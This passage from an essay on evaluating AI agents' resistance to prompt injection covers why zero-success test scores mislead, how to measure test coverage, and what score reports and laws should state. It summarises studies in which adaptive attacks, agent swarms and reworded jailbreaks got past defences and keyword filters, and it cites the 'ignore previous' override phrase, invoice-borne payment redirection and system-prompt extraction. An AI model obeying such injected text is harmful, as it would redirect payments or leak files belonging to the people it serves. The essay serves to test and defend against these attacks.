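An attacker who knows where the gap in testing is will use it every time, so the bottom row of the table applies. The 14% upper limit is therefore too low for a well-informed attacker. It is reasonable only for a mixed group of attackers who choose their methods without knowing what the testers left out. Once somebody publishes a method that works, more of that group will use it, and the lower rows of the table will apply to the group as well.

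A score of zero in one setting can reveal little about the risk in another. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt injection attempts all failed against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that had seen only the coding result might have let the model control its staff's computers.

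### How a zero can arise

So far the calculations have assumed that every attack in the test was a fair attempt and that every recorded failure was a real one. Neither is certain. A zero can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Why nothing succeeded | How to check |
|---|---|
| The system really resists these attacks | See whether skilled attackers who can revise their attacks also fail |
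| Nobody tried the class of attack that works | List every route into the system and try at least a few attacks on each |
| The attacks would have failed anyway | Run the same attacks with the defence switched off |
| Testers counted failed runs as safe | Confirm that the attack reached the agent and the run finished, and report the other runs separately |
| The judge missed successes | Give the judge some known successes, and compare its verdicts with records of what happened |

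Weak attacks are probably the easiest of these causes to overlook, because a test that uses them still runs without errors. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated red-teaming programs by running each one three times on the same 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications. Together, the programs broke 18 scenarios, but none broke more than 15 on its own. Four of the 18 were each broken by only one program, in only one of its three runs. Anyone who had tested one of those four scenarios with a different program would have recorded a zero for a system with a known weakness.

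In one scenario, which closely resembles the insurer's problem, a banking assistant reads an invoice in which the attacker has hidden an instruction to pay the wrong person. All four attack programs failed in all three runs. This should give the insurer little reassurance, because the assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and each program could plant only one message per run. By the exact version of the rule of three, a program that fails in three out of three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. Zhou and colleagues say that a negative result doesn't mean the agent is secure.

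Running attacks with the defence switched off is a good way to check whether they work at all. In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex had full access and no automatic review. The attacks could work on a capable model, but they hardly ever worked on the newest Claude models, even without auto mode. Old attacks can stop working altogether. Anthropic has stopped reporting one well-known injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores barely differed from one model to the next.

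An attack can also fail because it never reaches the model. The agent might not open the poisoned file, or the program might crash first. Zhou and colleagues excluded ten invalid or incomplete attempts from their results rather than count them as resistance. For its browser test, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, 12 of the 80 runs weren't scored because the model acting as judge returned errors. If they had counted those runs as safe and all 12 had been harmful, the reported rate of harmful runs would have been 15 percentage points too low.

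A judge may run without errors but still check for the wrong thing. In another of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a fixed rule for detecting leaked secrets missed three leaks because the secrets were sent in a form the rule didn't cover. They found the leaks by examining what had reached the receiving server. Missed successes also weaken the bound that a zero places on the true success rate. If a judge catches only half of all successes, a zero over 72 independent scenarios rules out only true rates above about 8%, rather than above about 4%.

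Even a zero that passes all these checks can come from an agent that does too little useful work. An insurer, for example, could get such a zero from an agent that never pays anybody. Singh and Srinivasa tested a restrictive sandbox, an enclosed environment that cut the agent off from the network. They observed no harm from any attack, but the agent completed only six of eight harmless tasks in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another. Some of those tasks required it to upload a report, which the sandbox prevented.

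### When the attacker can respond

Real resistance is the hardest of the five to check, because the result depends on how good the attackers are. With a fixed test set, attackers can't adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could. In its automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, measures how well they work and keeps the most promising versions. One defence had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test set, but an adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time.

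That defence was typical of the 12. Most originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a good evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". By that standard, how much a score of zero shows depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence.

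The models in that study are now old, and attacks that worked in 2025 often fail on current ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reported that attacks from a public red-teaming contest succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know whether prompt injection had been solved or the attackers had become too weak for the models.

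They built 100 scenarios in which a hidden instruction asks an agent to do something unrelated to its task. An agent that is booking a tutoring session, for example, might find a request to record somebody's blood pressure. Sixteen AI agents then worked together on each attack, sharing notes and copying each other's best ideas. With 150 attempts per scenario, they achieved the following against Google's Gemini 4 Argon:

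| Model behind the attacking agents | Scenarios broken, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 |

After any of the first three tests, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3%. The fourth attacker then broke 13% of the same scenarios, and 34% when allowed up to 320 attempts. The 3% bound was reasonable for the weaker attackers but did not predict how the stronger one would perform. The result also depended on the attacker's information, since Gemini 3.8 Flash broke eight scenarios instead of none when it could read the defending model's private reasoning.

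The strongest attacker broke 99 of the 100 scenarios on each of three other current models, all open-weight: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

These figures don't predict how often attacks will succeed in real use. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that surround Gemini in Google's products. The hidden requests were also harmless, and a model might have been more suspicious of a request to steal a password. The attacking agents also learned how well each attempt had done. Anthropic points out in its system card that real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair objection to treating an adaptive test as a forecast, but it is weaker for a product that anyone can buy and practise on at home.

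Testers can also disagree about what counts as adaptive. Anthropic groups its coding test with its adaptive evaluations, but the attacking program had practised on earlier models, using the same 40 scenarios, before Anthropic ran it against Opus 5. That makes the test harder than a fixed list of old attacks but easier than one in which the attacker practises on Opus 5 itself. A fixed list is still useful for checking, with little effort, that a new version hasn't lost its resistance to familiar attacks, but passing it doesn't show that a determined attacker will fail.

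### Did the zero mislead the decision?

Anthropic had to choose between auto mode and a default in which people approve actions themselves, not decide whether Claude Code was safe in absolute terms. In a direct comparison, its 1,053 paid testers rejected dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected only six that auto mode would have allowed. Both missed another 110. Asking people to approve every command on top of auto mode would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers also caught a smaller share as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

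Paid testers working on somebody else's project may be less careful than developers protecting their own. But Anthropic's usage data suggest that many developers aren't careful either. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, however, so they can say no when they think a request is worth reading.

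Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work and flagged sessions aren't typical.

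On this evidence, the change of default would have been defensible even if Trajectory Labs had never run its test, or if 4% of its attacks had succeeded. The zero therefore probably didn't mislead Anthropic about which default was safer, but it may well have misled other people about how safe the new default was. Before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", but also said, more modestly, that the risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. The Decoder reported the browser test under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article explained that the zero depended on auto mode.

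A developer who believes claims that prompt injection is solved has less reason to keep passwords away from an agent or to run it in a sandbox, which is what Willison recommends. Anthropic was more careful in its announcement than the headlines were. It warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Better than people, or good enough

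A comparison like Anthropic's can justify deployment when the new system replaces something people would otherwise keep doing, because refusing the system leaves the risk of the old practice in place. Rejecting a classifier for missing 11% of dangerous commands would make little sense if the alternative is a tired developer who misses 86%.

However, the comparison may not hold after a switch to auto mode, which lets agents work for hours without interruption, so they may propose more dangerous commands than before. In the experiment, people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. That leaves a comfortable margin for accidents, because agents in auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than when people were reviewing them.

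The experiment is weaker evidence about attacks, because its dangerous commands didn't come from someone who had studied the classifier and was trying to get past it. People make different mistakes, so an attack that fools one developer may fail with the next, but a trick that beats the classifier could work on everyone who uses auto mode until Anthropic changes it. A large advantage on ordinary dangerous commands can therefore shrink or disappear once attackers target the new system's weaknesses.

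A comparison with the old practice can't justify much when that practice was also unacceptable or didn't exist. If a hospital has never let software change drug doses without a doctor, the software being safer than a careless doctor isn't a good enough reason to start. A better average also isn't enough when a single failure could be ruinous or would harm people who never agreed to the risk. These decisions need an absolute limit on harm and evidence that the system will stay below it.

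The insurer is somewhere in between. If its clerks already pay one forged invoice in five, an agent that pays one in 25 would be an improvement, provided that fraudsters don't change their methods. But suppose they send 10,000 malicious invoices a year, each for the maximum of €500. The insurer would lose €20,000 at a success rate of 0.4% and €200,000 at 4%. A clean test of 72 scenarios with ten runs each isn't enough to predict which. If fraudsters found an untested route that worked 70% of the time, the loss would be €3.5 million.

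If the insurer can't afford that, it needs a safeguard that works even when the agent doesn't recognise the attack. It could have its bank freeze the agent's payments to new accounts whenever they reach €50,000 in total, until a member of staff has reviewed them. Fraudsters could then take at most €50,000 before a review, whether they used an email, an invoice or a photograph.

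## Whether the coverage of a test can be measured

Any upper bound on the insurer's total risk depends on a guess about how many fraudsters will use a method nobody tested. A measure of coverage could replace that guess, but calculating the percentage of attacks covered requires a total, and nobody can list every possible attack. Testers can instead compare a test with somebody else's list, or use the attacks they have found to estimate how much they have missed.

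### Five things a test can cover

A tester who wants to measure coverage should count the ways an attack can work separately from the routes by which it can enter, since a trick that fails in an email may work in a photograph. Harms, conditions of use and the attacker's effort need their own counts too. The insurer's 60 scenarios did better on some of these than on others:

| What a test can cover | What the insurer tried | Examples of what it left out |
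|---|---|---|
| Ways an attack can work | Instructions hidden in a single text | Instructions split across several messages |
| Entry points | Emails, attached documents, web pages | Photographs, notes from earlier calls |
| Harms | Redirected payments, leaked files, silly sentences | Honest claims wrongly rejected |
| Conditions of use | One claim at a time | Long exchanges with a claimant |
| Attacker effort | Fixed attacks, five tries each | Attackers who revise their work or try hundreds of times |

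More work on one row doesn't fill a gap in another.

### Crossing a list with a system

The list-based method starts from a published catalogue. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, collects techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP's top ten for language-model applications is much shorter and lists broad kinds of risk. The tester crosses the entries with the system's entry points and marks each cell tested, untested or not applicable. Four of OWASP's ten entries might give the insurer this table, if each tested route included at least one attempt to steal a customer's file and the insurer never trains its model on material from claimants:

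| Risk | Email | Attached document | Web page | Photograph | Call notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Unbounded consumption, such as a runaway computing bill | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Poisoning of training data | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

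The team has tested six of the 15 cells that apply, or 40%. If nobody had remembered the call notes, the last column would be missing and the same tests would cover six of 12 cells, or 50%, so forgetting an entry point raises the measured coverage.

The columns are easier to complete than the rows. Engineers can look up which sources the agent has permission to read, but the rows can only include risks that somebody has already thought of.

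Laws and company policies can also supply the rows. Yu and colleagues discuss AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its list of harms from eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies. AIR 2024 reports that the most comprehensive of three other benchmarks covered only 71% of the regulatory categories on that list. The gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups, both of which should worry an insurer whose AI agent decides claims. AIR 2024 covers harms thoroughly, but it tests models with single messages, so it poorly covers the conditions in which people use them.

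### When a filled cell covers only the wording

A cell marked "tested" may represent very little testing. Maiorano (2026) covered five of OWASP's ten categories in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* and explained why the other five couldn't be tested. Testing for misinformation, for example, requires judging whether an answer is true, which the simple test set-up couldn't do.

Maiorano built small imitation chat services with different defences and attacked them with 17 fixed probes. One service's only defence was a filter that refused messages matching any of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous" instructions. The six jailbreak probes produced 12 signs of success against a service with no defences and none against the one with the filter. Attempts to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, also stopped working.

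Maiorano then tried the filter on a larger set of 60 attacks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each one five times, with instructions to keep the intent but avoid the original trigger words. The filter blocked few of the originals and even fewer of the new versions:

| Attack | Blocked as written | Blocked when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Extracting the system prompt | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

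The filter was therefore weak before anyone reworded the probes. A coverage table from the first test would have listed jailbreaks as tested, with no successes, based on six probes whose wording the filter happened to detect.

Another defence looked effective by accident. One service limited how fast and how much people could use it but had nothing to stop jailbreaks, yet the first test found none there either. The attacking program had sent its requests so quickly that the service rejected many of them. When Maiorano slowed the requests for the second test, the service blocked none of them.

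The samples are small, and a single model wrote all the rewordings. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 by hand to see whether they kept the original intent. Most of the services only echoed what they received, so the results measure the filter, not a real model's resistance. A version with Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the filter had the same block rates, but the count included only one standard refusal and certain error codes, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

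Even so, the study gives testers a good reason to record more than a tick in each cell. The insurer's entry for attached documents could read "20 scenarios, five tries each, fixed attacks, six scenarios broken". A reader would then know that nobody had revised the attacks and that a reworded invoice might produce a different result.

### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Fixed wording is the norm in published benchmarks. In January 2026, Yu and colleagues sorted 210 of them by the kinds of risk they look for, and also recorded how they measure and report it:

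| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests known risks with fixed triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Searches for new forms of known risks | 33 | 16% |
| Treats a familiar machine-learning problem as a safety risk | 5 | 2% |
| Looks for risks nobody had foreseen | 2 | 1% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses single messages, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
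| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |

The first four rows add up to all 210 benchmarks. The familiar problems in the third row include models doing worse on data unlike their training data. One of the two benchmarks in the fourth row has several models interact, which can bring out behaviour, such as herding, that would not show up in any test of a single model.

Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish degrees of severity, only 14 give a principled reason for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others use their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or don't explain the scale. A pass or fail rate doesn't need a severity scale, because it counts minor and serious failures equally.

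The review counts every benchmark once, however few people use it, and it doesn't cover the private red-teaming that companies do before a release. Those companies may test more widely than the table suggests.

Even a benchmark that covered every harm would not show how often the dangerous situations arise, which is why Yu and colleagues found a tenfold gap in implied risk. For example, two chatbots might each give dangerous answers to 4% of test questions about medicines and each have a million conversations a month. If one in 1,000 of the first chatbot's conversations includes such a question, it will give about 40 dangerous answers a month. If the second is a shopping assistant and one in 10,000 of its conversations includes such a question, it will give about four.

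Yu and colleagues also converted failure rates into money and estimated a liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. The estimate is very rough because it multiplies several uncertain numbers, but a manager can compare it with the price of a safeguard, which she can't do with a failure rate of 4%.

### What programmers learned from counting lines

Programmers can measure coverage more exactly, because they know how many lines a program has. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. A test can't find a fault in code it never runs, so high coverage seems like a sign of good testing.

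Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 random selections from the developers' own tests and measured how much code each selection ran. They then planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each selection caught.

Test selections with higher coverage generally caught more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among selections of the same size, the relationship was weaker. For Joda Time, a program that handles dates, the correlation fell from between 0.80 and 0.85 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the selection and the type of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection hardly any better than counting the lines run. One reason is that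 a test can run a faulty line without checking whether the result is right.

Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method with Chen, Gopinath and others, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that developers don't build test sets by picking a fixed number of tests at random. Larger test sets also tend to cover more code, so holding the number of tests constant is bound to weaken the correlation between coverage and fault-finding, even if coverage is useful.

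Chen and colleagues tried a more realistic procedure on 231 real faults. They went through the available tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran new code. The resulting sets found more faults than random sets of the same size. But when they took sets that had found a fault and kept only enough tests for full coverage, many of the smaller sets missed the fault.

Coverage therefore seems to help testers choose what to test next, but it does little to help them decide when to stop. The insurer can likewise use its table to choose its next scenario, which should involve a photograph or a call note rather than another email.

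### Estimating what nobody has found

The total number of possible attacks can't be known, unlike the number of lines in a program, but statistics offers a partial substitute. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a company that helps to certify medical devices with a fuzzer, a program that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough when the fuzzer found nothing, and individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

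Böhme proposed to borrow a method that ecologists use. They can't catch every insect in a rainforest, but if many of the species in their nets have turned up only once, there are probably plenty more to find. The estimate behind this comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

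chance that the next find belongs to a new class ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of finds so far and f₁ is the number of classes found exactly once. If red teamers have made 40 successful attacks in 12 classes, and five of those classes appear once, the chance that the next success belongs to a new class is about 5/40, or 12.5%.

This works because each of the 40 successes can stand in for the next attack. If one is hidden, its class is missing from the other 39 only if it was the sole example. That is true of five of the 40, so the hidden attack would belong to an unseen class five times in 40. The next attack should belong to an unseen class about as often, provided it comes from the same source.

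The number of classes alone wouldn't have shown this. If the same 40 successes had fallen into 12 classes that each appeared at least twice, the estimate would have been zero.

At 12.5%, the team can expect to need about eight more successes to find a new class, which helps it decide whether further testing is worth the money. A related formula estimates how many classes remain unseen, though it often underestimates the number. If two of the 12 classes appeared exactly twice, it gives 5² / (2 × 2), or about six. With only 40 successes, these figures are rough, and the 12.5% could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to about 27%. It is the chance that a successful attack belongs to a new class, not the chance that an attack succeeds.

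When no attack has succeeded, the formula gives 0/0, so we can't learn anything about new classes from a count of successes alone. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem by classifying everything a program does, not just its failures. In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-reading program in 12 hours without causing a crash. The program followed thousands of different paths through its code, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would lead to a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or seven in a million. A crash would also have counted as new behaviour, so the chance of one was at most about seven in a million. After another 12 hours, the estimate was below one in a million.

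The insurer could do something similar if no attack had succeeded in its 300 runs. It would sort the runs by what the agent did, such as ignoring the hidden text, quoting it in a reply or reporting it to staff. If six kinds of behaviour appeared exactly once, the estimated chance of seeing a new kind in the next run, harmful or not, would be about 6/300, or 2%. But the estimate depends on how finely the insurer sorts the runs. If it recorded only "harmful" and "harmless", 300 harmless runs would give an estimate of zero, even if the insurer had learned little about the agent's behaviour.

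Some researchers have doubted that anyone can generalise from tested to untested software. Böhme cites John Rushby's comparison with a bridge, which engineers can test at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Software can respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs, and so can a filter, as Maiorano's rewordings showed. Böhme replies that the estimate doesn't rely on similar inputs having similar effects, though it does assume that future inputs come from the same source as past ones.

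That assumption is often false for attacks on AI agents. Böhme's figures apply only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate, so an estimate from a team that writes only emails does not cover attacks that use photographs. The estimate also covers only failures that the judge can recognise.

Estimates of the remaining risk are also less reliable when attackers learn from earlier attempts. Many fuzzers build new inputs from old ones that reached new code, much as a fraudster might build on an attack that nearly worked. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates are far too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on those estimates to decide when to stop testing would be "vastly misled" and might need to test for orders of magnitude longer.

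The estimate can also be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program that enters a rarely used section for the first time on its hundredth run. About a thousand pieces of code then run for the first time, so the formula gives 1,021/100, which is impossible for a probability. They propose counting the runs that contain something seen only once, rather than the things themselves, which gives 3/100 in the example. In tests on real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

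A red team could have both problems, since people learn from near misses and one good idea can produce many related attacks. The evidence for these methods also comes from conventional software, where a fuzzer can run millions of tests in a day. If an estimate based on 40 successful attacks on an AI agent suggests that much remains to be found, that is a useful reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is poor grounds for stopping.

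### A coverage score can mislead too

A coverage figure is itself a score and can be gamed. If buyers insisted on 90% coverage, a vendor could put one weak attack in every cell or mark the awkward cells not applicable, and Campbell's law predicts that some would. The Good–Turing estimate is just as easy to lower. A team with 40 successes could repeat its favourite attack 40 more times, which would halve the estimate from 5/40 to 5/80 without revealing anything new.

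A US standard already requires the tests for the most critical aircraft software to meet a strict form of code coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that this requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality, though later criticism of their method weakens their claim.

The case for a coverage table is much stronger if nobody adds its cells into a single score. A manager who sees that photographs are untested can ask for a test, even if the table is incomplete. A vendor that fills that cell by running one weak attack once has to state the number of attacks and tries beside it.

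A tidy table could still make the manager think it covers everything. Yu and colleagues suggest that testers treat a measured failure rate as a lower bound on the true risk and add a safety margin for what the test left out, as engineers do when they design a structure to bear more than the expected load. Somebody has to choose that margin, because it can't be read off the table. But a manager who can see nine untested cells has better grounds for a wide margin than one who sees only 4%.

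None of these studies tested whether managers make better decisions when they can see the gaps. It seems likely that they do, because a known gap often has a simple remedy. If the insurer can't test the agent on photographs before launch, it can have the agent pass every claim that includes one to a clerk.

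## What a score report should state, and what audits and laws require

A single percentage doesn't show what testers left out, so the report that comes with the score has to state it. The manager can send claims with photographs to a clerk only if somebody tells her that nobody tested photographs. Omissions can also change the score. The failure rate of System A, the uneven system from the earlier comparison, falls from 8% to 2% if testers skip malicious documents, its weakest class.

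### The 2% rewritten

Suppose System A is a claims agent, and its vendor wants to sell it to the insurer without having tested the fifth class. An honest report could still fit on one page, here with some invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and settings | System A, version 2.3, default settings; reads emails, web pages, chat messages, calendar invitations and attached documents; can pay up to €500 |
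| Safeguards | On; with them off, the same attacks succeeded in 46 of 200 scenarios |
| Scenarios and runs | 200 scenarios, 50 per tested class, one run each |
| Attempts allowed | One per scenario |
| Did the attacks adapt? | No, fixed test set |
| Judge | A language model; people confirmed all four failures, and found that it had missed 3 of the 46 successes with safeguards off |
| Emails | 1 of 50 (2%; 95% interval 0.1% to 10.6%) |
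| Web pages | 1 of 50 (same interval) |
| Chat messages | 1 of 50 (same interval) |
| Calendar invitations | 1 of 50 (same interval) |
| Attached documents | Untested |
| Worst class | Unknown, because one class is untested |
| Total, all classes equal | Between 1.6% and 21.6%, before sampling error |
| Who chose and paid for the test | The vendor chose the attacks and paid an outside firm to run them |
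| Expires | After six months, or sooner if the model, its tools or its payment limit changes, or if somebody publishes an attack that works |

The counts need a clear unit, such as prompts or responses. Kaur notes that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. That rate matters most to users, because they receive individual responses. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

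Adaptive attacks make it harder to decide what counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second independent trial would require someone else to start from scratch.

Without the row for attempts, a vendor could report the score for whichever number of attempts looked best. In one test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100.

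The expiry date matters because vendors keep changing their products. VentureBeat also reports that outside testers' attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first and less than 1% after two weeks of patching. Anybody who relied on the first figure a month later would have rejected the system for weaknesses that had mostly been fixed. Accepting a system that has become less secure is more dangerous. The insurer could do this by relying on an old report after giving the agent access to a new database.

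A buyer can see from the entry on who chose the attacks that the vendor may have avoided those it expected to succeed. The buyer still can't tell whether the vendor tested documents, saw 16 failures in 50 and then wrote "untested". Kaur proposes that developers register in advance which harms they will test and how the results will affect their decision. If System A's vendor had registered a plan to test documents, the insurer could ask what happened to the results.

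### Why "untested" must never become zero

If u is the failure rate in the untested class, the equal-weight total is

(2% + 2% + 2% + 2% + u) / 5 = 1.6% + u/5

Since u can range from 0% to 100%, the total could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. Sampling error in the four tested classes widens that range to about 0.4% to 24%.

If a tester enters zero in the empty row for documents, the average is 1.6%, which is better than the 2% from averaging only the tested classes. The vendor would therefore score better by skipping the documents than by testing them and doing as well as it did on emails. The full test gave 8%, five times the score with the false zero.

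A missing result can become a zero by accident. A spreadsheet's average function skips an empty cell, but somebody tidying the file may fill it with a zero, and then nobody can tell it from a real result. "0 of 50" is harder to enter by mistake because the tester also has to supply the number of tests.

A score report should mark an attack "not applicable" only if the attack cannot reach the system, and it should explain why it cannot. A vendor should not use the label just because few customers send attachments, since a fraudster can still send one.

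### From the report to a decision

The insurer could respond to the gap by testing the missing class, and even a small test, perhaps a day's work, would help a lot. If document attacks succeed 32% of the time, ten independent scenarios would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten attacks failed, the upper bound for that class would be about 26%, and the top of the range for the total would fall from 21.6% to about 6.8%, still above the insurer's 5% limit.

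The insurer could also remove the access the attack needs. If the agent can't open attachments, the fifth class no longer applies, and 2% is a fair summary of the remaining four. The report would then have to expire as soon as anyone turned attachments back on. Blocking attachments probably isn't worthwhile for this insurer, because most claims come with a repair invoice and the agent would have little left to do.

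Or the insurer could release the agent with limits, such as requiring a clerk's approval whenever a claim with an attachment involves a new bank account. Approval would protect the money even if every malicious document fooled the agent, provided the clerk checked the account properly. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending a customer's file to a stranger, so the insurer would also need to limit outgoing messages.

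The report doesn't show which of these options is best, because that depends on the consequences of a delay and how many clerks are free. But a manager who had seen only "2%, pass" would have had no reason to consider any of them.

### What existing proposals would add

Kaur's template for reporting a test with no successes has 22 fields to complete for each category of harm. It covers the statistics much more thoroughly than the table above. One field records how often the same attacks succeed against a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish this rate. The template has no field for who paid for the test or when the result expires.

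Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and drew up a checklist for people who design them. Under their checklist, designers should list the risks they exclude and the assumptions they make, such as English-only text or no tool use. They should call a result an "observed rate", reserve "probability" for calibrated estimates, and acknowledge that a pass guarantees nothing about untested risks. They should also state whose values they used to define harm.

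These practices are less common than one might expect. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. A reader can't tell from a disclaimer that "no test is perfect" whether a system has one untested class or ten. Even AIR 2024, which they praise for its coverage of regulations, reported an 89% refusal rate without an uncertainty interval and didn't fully record its settings.

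The row for safeguards follows a proposal from FAR.AI. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued that companies should report what a model can do without its safeguards as well as how it behaves with them. They tested four models, all now old, on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a weapon might make:

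| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

In the last column, o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 scored far higher on chemistry knowledge, so it would have been more dangerous if somebody had got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions harmless enough for the models to answer. The resulting scores are only a rough substitute for the figures they want companies to publish.

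*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a research survey, suggests that reports on AI agents also cover the agent's tools and memory, the attacker's abilities, and the conditions under which the operator would withdraw the agent. Stating those conditions is useful to the insurer because someone must decide before launch how many wrong payments would be too many.

Official guidance is less complete. NIST describes its draft on automated benchmarks as "preliminary best practices" and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective of an evaluation. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. The international guidance from NAAIMES excludes red-team testing and tests of agents, so it doesn't cover the insurer's test, which is both.

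NIST has also drafted templates for public documents about AI models and datasets. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that comments were open until 16 September 2026. The templates are voluntary, but NIST lets a company claim conformance only if it meets the stated requirements. A similar rule for score reports would let a buyer require conformance in one line of a contract instead of negotiating every field.

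### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The report doesn't have to state how many attempts testers made, or which kinds of attack they tried or left out. A developer could therefore comply with this part of the law without publishing enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the tests.

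The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". A developer that knowingly recorded an untested class of attack as zero might violate it. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a vague summary may not be misleading enough to violate it.

SB 53 wasn't written for buyers like the insurer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Forged repair invoices would cause far less harm than that. The law also places the duty to report on the company that trained the model, which may know nothing about the insurer's payment system. An insurer that wants the one-page report will have to require it in the purchase contract.

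New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the RAISE Act with California's law and parts of the EU's AI Act. All three generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them, so developers describe their own work.

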